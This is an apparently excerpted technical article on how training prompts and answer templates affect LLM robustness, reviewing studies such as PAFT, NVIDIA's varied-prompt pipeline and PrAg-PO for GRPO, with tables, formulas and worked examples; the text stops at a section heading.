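Some of the improvement during reinforcement learning may be recovery from a badly chosen template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested base models before any reinforcement learning. It compared DeepSeek's conversational template for R1-Zero (the R1 template) with the Qwen-Math template, which asks for a boxed answer. It also tested prompts with four solved examples and prompts with only the question.

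The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with greedy decoding.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Both models did best with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data included questions joined directly to answers, so a bare question resembled text they had been trained on. The Llama and DeepSeek models in the study, by contrast, were more likely to answer a question instead of continuing the text when it came in the R1 template.

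The 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7 points lower with the Qwen-Math template than with the question alone. Reinforcement learning under that template could raise the model's score by more than 11 points just by restoring performance it already had. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. When training uses only one template, the reward measures this recovery only under that template.

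The score of 0.0% under the R1 template may reflect unreadable answers as well as failed reasoning. Either way, a template can hold training back, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout fails. A score of zero does not rule out learning, since sampling several varied responses can produce an occasional success where greedy decoding produces none.

The prompt can also affect how a model learns to reason. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with five instructions placed before the questions. The instructions were to reason step by step, make a plan, reason in code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that the prompt did not contain.

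Each of the five instructions produced a model with a distinct style of response, and each trained model did better than the original model given the same instruction. The instruction about missing examples gave the largest average improvement, ahead of the usual request for step-by-step reasoning. The choice of training prompt therefore affects some of the behaviour the model learns. But a distinctive style is not in itself a weakness. To show that a model depends on its training prompt, researchers have to change the prompt after training.

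### Agents that depend on their training prompt

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) did this with agents, which are models that choose a series of actions to reach a goal. They used two text-based environments. In BabyAI-Text, an agent moves around a grid of objects, and in TWC-Medium, it does household tasks that require common sense.

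The researchers wrote four versions of the prompt, all with the same information about the goal, the surroundings, the inventory and the possible actions. One separated these parts with line breaks, another changed their order, a third enclosed them in tags, and the fourth wrote them as ordinary prose. They then trained models with PPO on a single version and tested them on all four.

On the training prompt, Flan-T5 models with 78 million and 780 million parameters reached success rates above 90% in TWC-Medium, compared with at most 45% before training. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached about 85%, up from at most 20%. But performance fell significantly when the prompt changed. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, which they define as a significantly higher expected reward on the training prompt than on some other prompt that contains the same information.

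This drop occurred because the change of prompt altered which actions the agents chose. Misplaced brackets cannot explain it, because the agents did not write free-form answers for a program to search. The researchers calculated the probability of each available action and had the agent choose among them, so every choice was valid.

The definition also includes gaps that existed before training, when the smaller Flan-T5 and GPT-Neo already had uneven results. The 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 was more consistent before training, so it is a better test of whether training caused the dependence.

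These models are also smaller and older than most models used in RLVR experiments, and they chose actions without writing out any reasoning. The study shows that reinforcement learning on one prompt can make a model's decisions depend on that prompt, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a current reasoning model.

### Supervised and reinforcement training on one answer format

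Other kinds of training besides reinforcement learning can create this dependence. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical questions in one of three formats: multiple choice, a short text answer or a ranked list of possible answers.

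For supervised fine-tuning, a larger reasoning model wrote the example responses, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded responses written by the model being trained. Both methods used the same collection of medical questions. The researchers then tested every model in all three formats.

The table gives average accuracy over the medical benchmarks. A language model judged whether short answers and list items matched the reference answer. A list counted as correct if any item matched.

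| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Supervised, short answer | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement, short answer | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Supervised, ranked list | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
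| Reinforcement, ranked list (accuracy reward) | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% |
| Reinforcement, ranked list (judge-scored ranking reward) | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% |

The model that learned ranked lists by imitation behaved like the hypothetical box-only model. It kept writing lists when the prompt asked for something else, so the scoring program often could not extract an answer. This happened without any reinforcement learning, so a binary reward cannot be the only cause of the weakness.

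The supervised models did better on the other formats after training on multiple choice or short answers, while the reinforcement-trained models did better after training on ranked lists. The supervised multiple-choice model's 57.7% should be treated with some caution because its lists averaged about 142 items, many of them repeated, and a long list has more chances to include the right answer. On a measure that gives more credit for placing the right answer near the top, its lead over the corresponding reinforcement-trained model fell from about 18 points to 7.

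These numbers come from the first version of the paper, published in September 2025, which concluded that reinforcement learning was more robust across formats. The January 2026 revision, retitled *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, reversed that conclusion. It reports that supervised fine-tuning was more stable and that the instability of reinforcement learning depended strongly on the reward. The researchers also tested 15 existing models and found that robustness across formats ranged from 35% to 100%.

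The earlier numbers give mixed support to the new conclusion about supervised fine-tuning, but they do show that the choice of reward affects accuracy. Among the models trained by reinforcement to produce ranked lists, changing only the reward raised short-answer accuracy from 19.0% to 30.4%. The model trained by reinforcement to give short answers did worse than the starting model even on short answers, so its 3.6% on lists may reflect a failed training run more than dependence on one format.

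AlphaMed, a medical model from another team, also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained by reinforcement learning on the same question set in multiple-choice form. It scored 40.5% on multiple choice, close to the 39.3% of the equivalent model in the table, but only 9.5% on short answers, where the other model scored 46.3%. Two training runs can end with nearly equal scores in the training format and very different scores in another, as the theoretical result allows. AlphaMed's short-answer score rose to 24.5% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so it still had at least some of the knowledge that had seemed to be missing.

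## Adding varied prompts to supervised training data

A developer can make a model less dependent on one template by varying the prompts in its supervised training data. The problems and correct answers stay the same, and only the text around them changes. If some examples require the answer in a box and others require it in double brackets, a model that always uses a box can't reproduce every example, so the training objective favours following the format instruction.

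Writing thousands of prompts by hand would take too long, so NVIDIA has a language model write them. NVIDIA published its guide to the method in May 2026, five months after its report on Nemotron 3 Nano. The guide covers multiple-choice questions, but developers could adapt the method to mathematics or programming.

### Generating the prompts

The pipeline starts from two hand-written lists. One contains the ten answer formats, each paired with its search pattern for extracting the answer, and the other contains five preambles. Combining every format with every preamble gives 50 starting points.

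For each new prompt, the pipeline picks a starting point at random and one option for each of six style settings:

| Setting | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence type | Imperative, interrogative, declarative | 3 |
| Tone | Formal, neutral, concise, encouraging, strict | 5 |
| Strictness | Low, medium, high | 3 |
| Verbosity | Concise, standard, detailed | 3 |
| Subject area | General, STEM, humanities | 3 |
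| Order of the parts | Eight arrangements of preamble, problem and format instruction | 8 |

Multiplying these numbers gives 3,240 possible styles, or 162,000 combinations of style and starting point. NVIDIA's example run generates 1,000 prompts, which cover at most 0.6% of the combinations. Individual options still recur often, with each answer format appearing about 100 times and each arrangement about 125 times.

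A language model (Qwen3-235B-A22B in the published code) then writes each prompt in three steps. It first rewords the preamble in the chosen style, without mentioning the answer format, so that the preamble can go with any format. Next it rewords the format instruction, and finally it joins the two in the chosen order, leaving a placeholder for the problem.

Four automatic judges check the result. Three of them answer yes or no:

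- Does the format instruction actually require the intended format?
- Does it agree with the extraction pattern?
- Does the assembled prompt read coherently?

The fourth judge rates the preamble's tone, verbosity and clarity from 0 to 3. The pipeline keeps a prompt only if it passes all three yes-or-no checks and its preamble scores at least 2. According to NVIDIA, about 15% to 20% of prompts fail at least one yes-or-no check. A developer who wants 1,000 usable prompts therefore has to generate at least 1,180 to 1,250.

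The coherence check matters because the model writes the preamble without being told where it will go. One of the five starting preambles, "Choose the correct answer from the options below", makes no sense if it comes after the options.

In the published code, the model that writes the prompts also judges them, so it may overlook its own mistakes. A developer could also test each prompt more directly by having a model answer a few questions under it and checking whether the extraction pattern finds a letter.

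### One question from start to finish

The table follows the question about the capital of France through the pipeline. The generated wording is an illustration.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick a starting point | Double brackets, with the preamble "Consider each option and pick the correct one" |
| Pick a style | Imperative, formal, medium strictness, concise, general subject; format instruction first and preamble last |
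| Write the preamble | "Identify the correct option." |
| Write the format instruction | "Conclude your response with the chosen letter in double brackets, as in ((X))." |
| Assemble the prompt | Format instruction, placeholder, preamble |
| Judge the prompt | Passes the yes-or-no checks; preamble scores 3 |
| Insert the problem | The question and its four options replace the placeholder |

The finished prompt reads:

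> Conclude your response with the chosen letter in double brackets, as in ((X)).
>
> What is the capital of France?
> A) London
> B) Berlin
> C) Paris
> D) Madrid
>
> Identify the correct option.

For supervised fine-tuning, the prompt also needs an example response for the model to imitate. That response should include the reasoning that leads to Paris and end with `((C))`.

A developer who changes only the prompts in an existing dataset may end up with responses that no longer match them. If the new prompt asks for a different answer format but the stored response still ends with `\boxed{C}`, the example teaches the model to ignore the format instruction. In NVIDIA's mixture, 75% of multiple-choice examples get a varied prompt, and nine of the ten formats ask for something other than a boxed letter. If the formats were equally common and every stored response ended in a box, about two thirds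 of the multiple-choice examples would have responses that contradict their instructions.

The guide explains how to replace the prompts but not how to update the stored responses. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used GPT-OSS 120B to generate the reasoning in its science examples. It also used language-model judges to check the prompt variants for strict format compliance. This filtering could catch responses that don't match their new prompts, if the judges compared the two.

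### Why the instruction and the extraction pattern must agree

If the language model rewords "inside double brackets" as "in brackets" and the judges miss the change, the extraction pattern still looks for a letter inside double brackets. A response ending in `(C)` follows the new instruction, but the program finds no answer and marks it wrong.

In reinforcement learning, this error would give no reward to a rollout ending in `(C)` and full reward to one ending in `((C))`, despite the extra brackets. GRPO would then push the model away from the format requested in the prompt.

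Failures to extract an answer can account for a large part of the apparent difference in accuracy between output formats. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, using five families of output format and 140,000 responses. Differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the response.

When a prompt's instruction and pattern agree, the prompt can be used for both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompt, the pattern and the correct letter, not an example response. For the France question, the verifier would look for a letter in double brackets and compare it with C. For a prompt with a different template, it would use that template's pattern.

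NVIDIA's *Nemotron Nano Prompt Sensitivity*, a published version of the code, presents the prompts as material for reinforcement learning. The Nemotron 3 Nano report describes using varied prompts and formats in both stages of training.

### Choosing the share of canonical prompts

The final step mixes the new prompts into existing training data. For each multiple-choice example, a program uses the canonical prompt with 25% probability and otherwise draws a prompt at random from the generated pool. The canonical prompt asks the model to answer the question and put the letter in a box on the last line.

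The program treats an example as a multiple-choice question if the question has lettered options or the response contains a box, and it skips all other examples. Mathematics solutions often end with a boxed number, so the program could also misclassify mathematics problems as multiple-choice questions and add an instruction to choose a letter.

The table shows how the canonical share changes the training data. The figures are based on one million multiple-choice examples and a pool of 1,000 varied prompts, with the pool's ten answer formats used equally.

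| Canonical share | Examples with the canonical prompt | Examples per varied prompt | Examples asking for a boxed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 25% | 250,000 | 750 | 32.5% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 950 | 14.5% |

With a canonical share of 90%, a model that always wrote a box would use the right format for 91% of the examples, so training would do little to teach it the other formats. NVIDIA warns that the model would stay sensitive to changes in the prompt. It also warns that a share of 5% would hurt performance on the canonical prompt.

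It is less clear why a low share would be a problem, since even at 5%, the canonical prompt would appear about 50 times as often as any one varied prompt. That might be enough practice for a model that had learned to follow format instructions in general. NVIDIA chose 25% after internal testing but published no scores for different shares, so developers with other data or models would need to test the ratio themselves.

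### Did the varied prompts make Nemotron more stable?

Neither NVIDIA's comparison with Qwen3 and GPT-OSS nor a comparison with earlier versions of Nemotron can show whether the varied prompts helped. The accuracy of early checkpoints varied by up to 15 points between phrasings, while Nemotron 3 Nano's sensitivity scores were all below 1. But those scores are standard deviations rather than gaps between prompts, and they come from different benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Nano had also had more training of every kind than the early checkpoints.

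Nemotron 3 Nano's average sensitivity score of 0.61 is less than half of GPT-OSS 20B's 1.38, but this doesn't prove that training on varied prompts roughly halved sensitivity. The models come from different companies, and neither the guide nor the sensitivity analysis in the technical report includes a version of Nemotron trained without the varied prompts.

### Testing on unseen prompts

In *PAFT* (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared training on many prompts with training on one. They trained LLaMA3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that does not produce long reasoning by default, on four datasets of commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

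Ten language models generated the prompts. Half of their instructions included human-written examples, to encourage quality, and half included none, to encourage variety. The researchers randomly split the prompts into 400 for training and 50 for testing. During training, the program picked a prompt, used it for a few steps and then picked another.

All versions of the model used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives their results on the 50 test prompts, averaged over five tests (one dataset has two difficulty levels).

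| Training prompts | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by people | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| The prompt with the highest training accuracy | 80.3% | 3.6 points |
| One prompt optimized for robustness (BATprompt) | 81.6% | 3.5 points |
| One prompt optimized for accuracy (ZOPO) | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| Many prompts (PAFT) | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

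The PAFT row uses the version that changed prompts every four steps. The paper's headline figure is slightly higher, at 87.57%, but it combines results from versions that changed prompts at different rates. Using one figure rather than the other makes little difference to the comparison.

Training on many prompts made accuracy higher and less variable. The effect was especially clear on Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a word refers to, where accuracy rose from 78.2% (standard deviation 8.0 points) with one human-written training prompt to 82.0% (standard deviation 1.2 points) with many prompts.

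Training on a single prompt also made the model less sensitive to prompt changes than it was before fine-tuning. A narrow set of prompts therefore does not always increase sensitivity, at least when the starting model does a task poorly. The original model averaged only 45.2% on Winogrande, where each question has two options. This is below chance, so the model may often have failed to give a readable answer.

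The pool of training prompts may not need to be large. In most cases, about ten good prompts gave strong results, and adding more helped only slightly. NVIDIA's pool is a hundred times larger, but it has to cover ten answer formats and many more questions.

The PAFT model also answered faster. Testing it took about an hour on average, compared with more than four hours for each model trained on a single prompt. Wei and colleagues attribute the speed to shorter responses. Shorter responses would not necessarily help a reasoning model, which may need the extra text to solve the problem.

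The test prompts were new, but they came from the same ten language models as the training prompts. The results therefore show robustness to new wordings, but not to prompt styles that were missing from the training pool.

### A comparison on 52 tasks

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit in a broader comparison, *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested fine-tuning with varied formats and four other robustness methods on eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 52 tasks were multiple-choice and classification problems, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The formats differed in spacing, punctuation, capitalization and answer labels, but not in wording.

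The baseline was few-shot prompting with no extra training. Each prompt contained two solved examples in the same format as the question. For each method, the researchers measured the spread in accuracy across ten formats and tested whether it was significantly smaller than the few-shot spread.

| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Accuracy compared with few-shot prompting |
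|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects the model's average preference for each answer | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Template ensembles | Averages the answer probabilities over several formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning with varied formats | Trains the model on differently formatted examples | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

For fine-tuning, six of the remaining models showed no significant difference in spread, and one had a larger spread. One of the two other methods, sensitivity-aware decoding, penalizes answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the prompt are replaced. It had the worst average ranking of the main methods. The other added a training penalty for disagreement between formats, which gave lower accuracy and larger spreads than ordinary fine-tuning with varied formats.

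These results do not directly contradict PAFT, because the two studies used different baselines. PAFT compared training on many prompts with training on one. Seleznyov and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on varied formats with one that was not fine-tuned but had solved examples in its prompt. They did not test fine-tuning on a single format, so their comparison cannot show whether varying the format was better than using only one.

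The kind of variation may matter too. PAFT's prompts differed in wording as well as layout, and each task had its own pool. Varied wording may teach a model more about a task than varied punctuation does. Neither study trained a model to follow different answer-format instructions after a long chain of reasoning, which is the purpose of NVIDIA's pipeline.

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested the methods on data that did not fit the methods' assumptions. In one test, they changed the class balance so that 90% of examples had the same correct label. This hurt batch calibration most, because it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. Its average rank among five methods worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, where 1 is best. Fine-tuning kept its average rank of 1.7, although its scores also fell.

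Another test used new combinations of familiar format elements. For example, a model might have seen capitalized field names and Roman-numeral options in training, but never together. Fine-tuned models did about as well on these combinations as on formats drawn in the usual way. This is mildly encouraging for NVIDIA's approach, since 1,000 prompts cover so few of the possible combinations. However, fine-tuning had done little to reduce sensitivity to format, so the models had little robustness to lose when the combinations were new.

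Fine-tuning did worst when the training examples came from an outside dataset. Even with varied formats, average accuracy was lower than with few-shot prompting. Much of the accuracy gain in the main comparison therefore came from training on suitable examples, not from the variety of formats. Seleznyov and colleagues acknowledge that other training settings might have given better results.

Calibration and template ensembles are also hard to apply to a reasoning model in their original form, because they need the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, and a reasoning model writes a different chain of reasoning each time before it answers. On the same tasks, all eight models were more sensitive to format when they wrote an answer than when the researchers took the most probable option, so methods tested on option probabilities may address only part of this sensitivity.

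Larger models may have less to gain from this kind of training. On ten of the tasks, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had average spreads of 3.2 and 4.5 points with few-shot prompting, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. However, Sadrieh cites an earlier test in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart.

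## Reinforcement learning with many prompt templates

Reinforcement learning can also use varied prompts, and it doesn't need an example response for each one. The training program places each problem in a template drawn from a pool, and the model earns its reward under that template. Lu, Huang and Balestriero (2026) tried this on competition mathematics in *Prompt Augmentation Scales up GRPO Training on Mathematical Reasoning*. A May 2026 revision, included in Lu (2026), *Master’s Project Report*, calls the method Prompt Augmented Policy Optimization (PrAg-PO).

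The main goal was higher accuracy and steadier training on a fixed set of problems, so most of the experiments test whether varied templates make a model better at mathematics, and only one tests prompt sensitivity.

### One training step

PrAg-PO changes two parts of ordinary GRPO, the choice of template (step 2) and the scoring (step 4):

1. The program draws 128 problems from the training set.
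2. For each problem, it draws one template at random, with every template equally likely, and inserts the problem.
3. The model generates eight rollouts for each prompt.
4. The program scores each rollout for accuracy and adds the format reward that belongs to its template.
5. It converts the eight rewards in each group into advantages.
6. It splits the batch into four parts of 32 problems, or 256 rollouts, and updates the model once on each part.

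Let $T_k(q)$ be problem $q$ placed in template $k$, and let $R_k$ be that template's reward. Training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.80,\,1.28)\,A_i\bigr)\right]$$

where

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid T_k(q),\,y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid T_k(q),\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The expectation is over problems, templates and groups of rollouts. The sum runs over all $N$ tokens in a group, where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current model's probability for that token divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. The advantage $A_i$ is computed from $R_k$ as in standard GRPO. The template therefore affects both the text on which those probabilities depend and the reward.

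The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.80 and 1.28. When a rollout has a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing a token's probability once it reaches 1.28 times the old value. When the advantage is negative, the objective stops decreasing the probability once it falls to 0.80 times the old value. These uneven limits come from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more. PrAg-PO also removes the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

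A group of 32 problems contains about 12 different templates on average when the pool has 13, and about 21 when the pool has 35. Each update therefore combines evidence from many templates, although each problem appears in only one template at a time.

### What the combined reward favours

Suppose the template for the question about the capital of France requires the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, with the chosen letter in a box. Four rollouts, half as many as PrAg-PO uses, cover the possible outcomes. Lu describes a reward with an accuracy part and a format part, each between 0 and 1, but doesn't give their weights. The table adds them with equal weight, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. The last column gives the advantages under a strict verifier, which rewards a rollout only if it passes both checks.

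| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage under a strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, with the tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Paris, without the tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Berlin, with the tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Berlin, without the tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The four sums have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which gives the advantages of ±1.41. With the sum, the update no longer discourages the sound reasoning in the second rollout. But it doesn't discourage the well-formatted answer of Berlin either, because a correct answer in the wrong layout gets the same total reward as a wrong answer in the right layout.

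Adding a format reward to the accuracy reward can encourage mistakes. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and seven have the right format, those seven get an advantage of +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. The update makes the seven wrong solutions slightly more probable because their tags are correct. With a reward for accuracy alone, the group would have had no effect.

The sum helps most while the right format is rare. Suppose half the rollouts in a large group are correct and 20% have the right format, independently of whether they are correct. With the sum, the average advantage of a correct rollout is 1.56 higher than that of a wrong one, compared with 0.67 under the strict verifier. Once 90% of rollouts have the right format, the gap is 1.71 with the sum and 1.81 under the strict verifier, so the sum no longer gives correctness a stronger signal.

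All eight rollouts in a group share a template so that their rewards are comparable. A mixed group might contain four correct rollouts, two from a template with no format requirement and two from a tagged template whose tags the model left out. Their rewards would be 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. Part of that difference would come from which template each rollout got. This effect would largely cancel out over many samples, but it would add noise in a small group.

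*Transform-Augmented GRPO Improves Pass@k* (Le, Mroueh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately mixes several phrasings of a question within a group and pools their rewards. If every rollout fails under one phrasing but some succeed under another, the pooled group still has a training signal. Pooling is easier to justify when only the question's wording changes and the same reward applies to every phrasing.

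### The two template pools

Lu and colleagues collected 13 templates, mostly from open models and evaluation software, and sorted them into four families.

| Family | What the template does | Templates | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek style | Asks for reasoning and answer in separate pairs of tags | 4 | Partial credit for each required tag |
| Free-form | Lets the model lay out its reasoning as it likes | 4 | Always 1 for three templates; one looks for "The final answer is:" |
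| Explicit chain of thought | Begins the response with "Let's think step by step" | 3 | Always 1 for two templates; one looks for "The final answer is:" |
| Reflection | Asks for a solution and then a check, each in its own tags | 2 | Partial credit for each required marker |

A format reward that is always 1 has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The format reward therefore affects training with only eight of the 13 templates. Three of the tagged templates also supply the first opening tag for the model to continue from, which Lu and colleagues found sped up learning.

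For DeepSeek-style templates, a simple format check awards a quarter of a point for each of four tags that appears exactly once. If the template supplies the first tag, each of the other three is worth a third of a point instead. The program doesn't check the order of the tags, since the models learned it anyway. Training could collapse early under a stricter rule that withheld the format reward from responses that continued for more than 70 characters after the boxed answer.

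The code printed in Lu's report appears to contain a mistake. For one reflection template, a quarter of the format reward depends on a closing answer tag that isn't in the template's instructions. A response that follows the instructions exactly can earn only 0.75, and adding the tag would earn the rest. If the researchers trained with this code, they rewarded the model for departing slightly from the instructions.

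The researchers used the pool of 13 templates for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they removed the two reflection templates because its responses already expressed self-doubt often and the templates slightly lowered its accuracy in training. They then added 23 templates written by ChatGPT and the model's own default template, making 35 in total. Lu reports that this model benefited substantially from the larger pool but gives no scores for training it with the smaller pool.

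The templates vary in wording and layout, but the accuracy check always looks for the final answer in a box. A model that boxed every answer regardless of instructions would lose nothing on any of the 13 templates, but it would be penalized on NVIDIA's prompts, which use ten answer formats. PrAg-PO can teach a model to put its reasoning in tags on request, but it gives no practice in replacing `\boxed{C}` with `((C))`.

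### Why averaging over templates might help

Lu explains the method as a form of regularization, meaning a constraint that keeps training from fitting accidental features of its data. The explanation starts from the gradient, which is the direction in which an update would change the model's weights. For template $k$, the gradient averaged over all training problems splits into two parts:

$$G_k(\theta)=G_{\text{shared}}(\theta)+\xi(k;\theta)$$

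The shared part improves mathematical reasoning under every template. The other part, $\xi$, comes from one template's wording, output structure and format reward. Single-template training follows both parts at every step and may gradually overfit to that template. PrAg-PO follows the average over the pool:

$$\mathbb{E}_k[G_k(\theta)]=G_{\text{shared}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_k[\xi(k;\theta)]$$

If the template-specific parts average to zero, only the shared part remains. Lu presents this as an ideal case and in practice assumes only that the template-specific parts point in less consistent directions than the shared part. Averaging then shrinks them but doesn't remove them.

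Each update can be represented by two numbers, its effect on reasoning and its effect on a layout habit. Three templates might give (1, 0.9), (1, −0.3) and (1, −0.6). Training on only the first would strengthen the habit almost as much as the reasoning, but averaging all three gives (1, 0), which strengthens the reasoning and leaves the habit unchanged.

Averaging shrinks the unwanted, template-specific parts more when the templates differ more. If these parts were independent, equally large and zero on average, their mean over 13 templates would typically be about 28% as large as a single one, and their mean over 35 about 17%. The real templates are less independent than this, because four of the 13 differ from another template only in the words that begin the response, and all four DeepSeek-style templates reward the same tags.

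Averaging also cannot remove a habit that every template encourages. If all three templates in the example strengthened boxing by 0.5, the average effect would still be 0.5. Although the box is a feature of the prompts, averaging over this pool preserves it as if it were part of the shared gradient. The argument therefore supports robustness only to features that vary within the pool.

Lu did not measure the gradients, so the evidence for the argument is indirect, and other mechanisms could produce the same results. For example, a new template may let the model solve a problem on which it had always failed. *P^2O* (2026) tested this on *DeepMath-5K*, a set of training problems, with templates written by an automatic prompt optimizer. For each of 1,980 hard problems, the test compared six rollouts from the bare problem with six from the problem in an optimized template. The templates restored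 differences in reward where they had been scarcest, so GRPO could learn from those problems again.

PrAg-PO draws its templates at random instead of optimizing them, so it probably rescues fewer problems. But it returns to each problem many times. One of its best results took 2,720 training steps, which is about 41 passes through the training set, with each problem appearing about three times in each of the 13 templates.

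### Accuracy on three small models

The researchers trained all three models on the same 8,523 problems, the harder levels of the MATH dataset. They compared PrAg-PO with their own runs of GRPO and DAPO. Their version of DAPO has the same uneven limits as PrAg-PO and no drift penalty, so it is the closer comparison. They left out DAPO's procedure for replacing groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, because it would have made the amount of computation vary.

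The tests were five mathematics benchmarks: AIME24, a set of AMC competition problems, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The table, from Lu's report, gives an average over benchmarks, which counts each benchmark equally, and an average over questions, which counts each question equally.

| Model | Average over | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Benchmarks | 33.1% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 45.2% |
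| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Questions | 37.4% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Benchmarks | 48.9% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Questions | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Benchmarks | 25.2% | 48.7% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | 32.9% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |

PrAg-PO has the highest score in every row. Its lead over DAPO ranges from about 1 point to almost 5, while the total gains from training are roughly 9 to 31 points, so reinforcement learning with one template would have produced most of the improvement.

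The tests used only each model's default template. For the distilled model, this was one of the 35 templates in the training pool, and PrAg-PO drew it for about 3% of problems. NVIDIA had warned that giving the canonical prompt a 5% share would hurt performance on that prompt, but even with a smaller share, the distilled model was more accurate than with single-template training. However, NVIDIA was describing a data mixture with ten answer formats, while PrAg-PO's other templates all had the model practice putting its answer in a box, as the default template requires.

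### Delayed collapse and the format rewards

Long runs of GRPO often end in training collapse, a sharp drop in accuracy. According to Lu, the single-template baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO could keep improving for more than 2,000. PrAg-PO also eventually collapsed in at least some runs.

A developer can avoid collapse by stopping training early, so delaying collapse matters only if the extra steps raise accuracy. They did for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose best checkpoints came at steps 2,480 and 2,720. The other two models performed best between steps 720 and 1,520, so longer training explains less of their improvement.

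Researchers often link collapse to a fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choice of the next token is:

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.056. Lu and colleagues found that GRPO and DAPO became unstable soon after average entropy fell below 0.05, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with varied templates trained at that level for about 2,000 steps. Varied templates did not consistently keep entropy higher than DAPO did, but in the later experiments their entropy curve was smoother and its large swings came later. This pattern fits the averaging argument better than the idea that varied prompts keep the model's choices random.

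A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also delayed collapse. Raising the penalty's weight in GRPO from 0.001 to 0.04 made training last much longer, but accuracy was substantially lower than with varied templates.

Without the format rewards, but with the same varied templates, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower throughout and training collapsed near step 1,500. The model mostly answered in free form instead of using the requested layouts, because the accuracy check accepted a boxed answer with or without the tags. Varying the prompts has little effect if the same response can earn full reward under all of them.

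This experiment shows that varied templates need format rewards in this setting, but not whether a format reward would be enough without the variety. It lacks a run of DAPO with a single tagged template and that template's format reward. If such a run also trained stably for thousands of steps, more of the stability should be attributed to the format reward and less to the variety of templates.

### How much of the accuracy gain is secure

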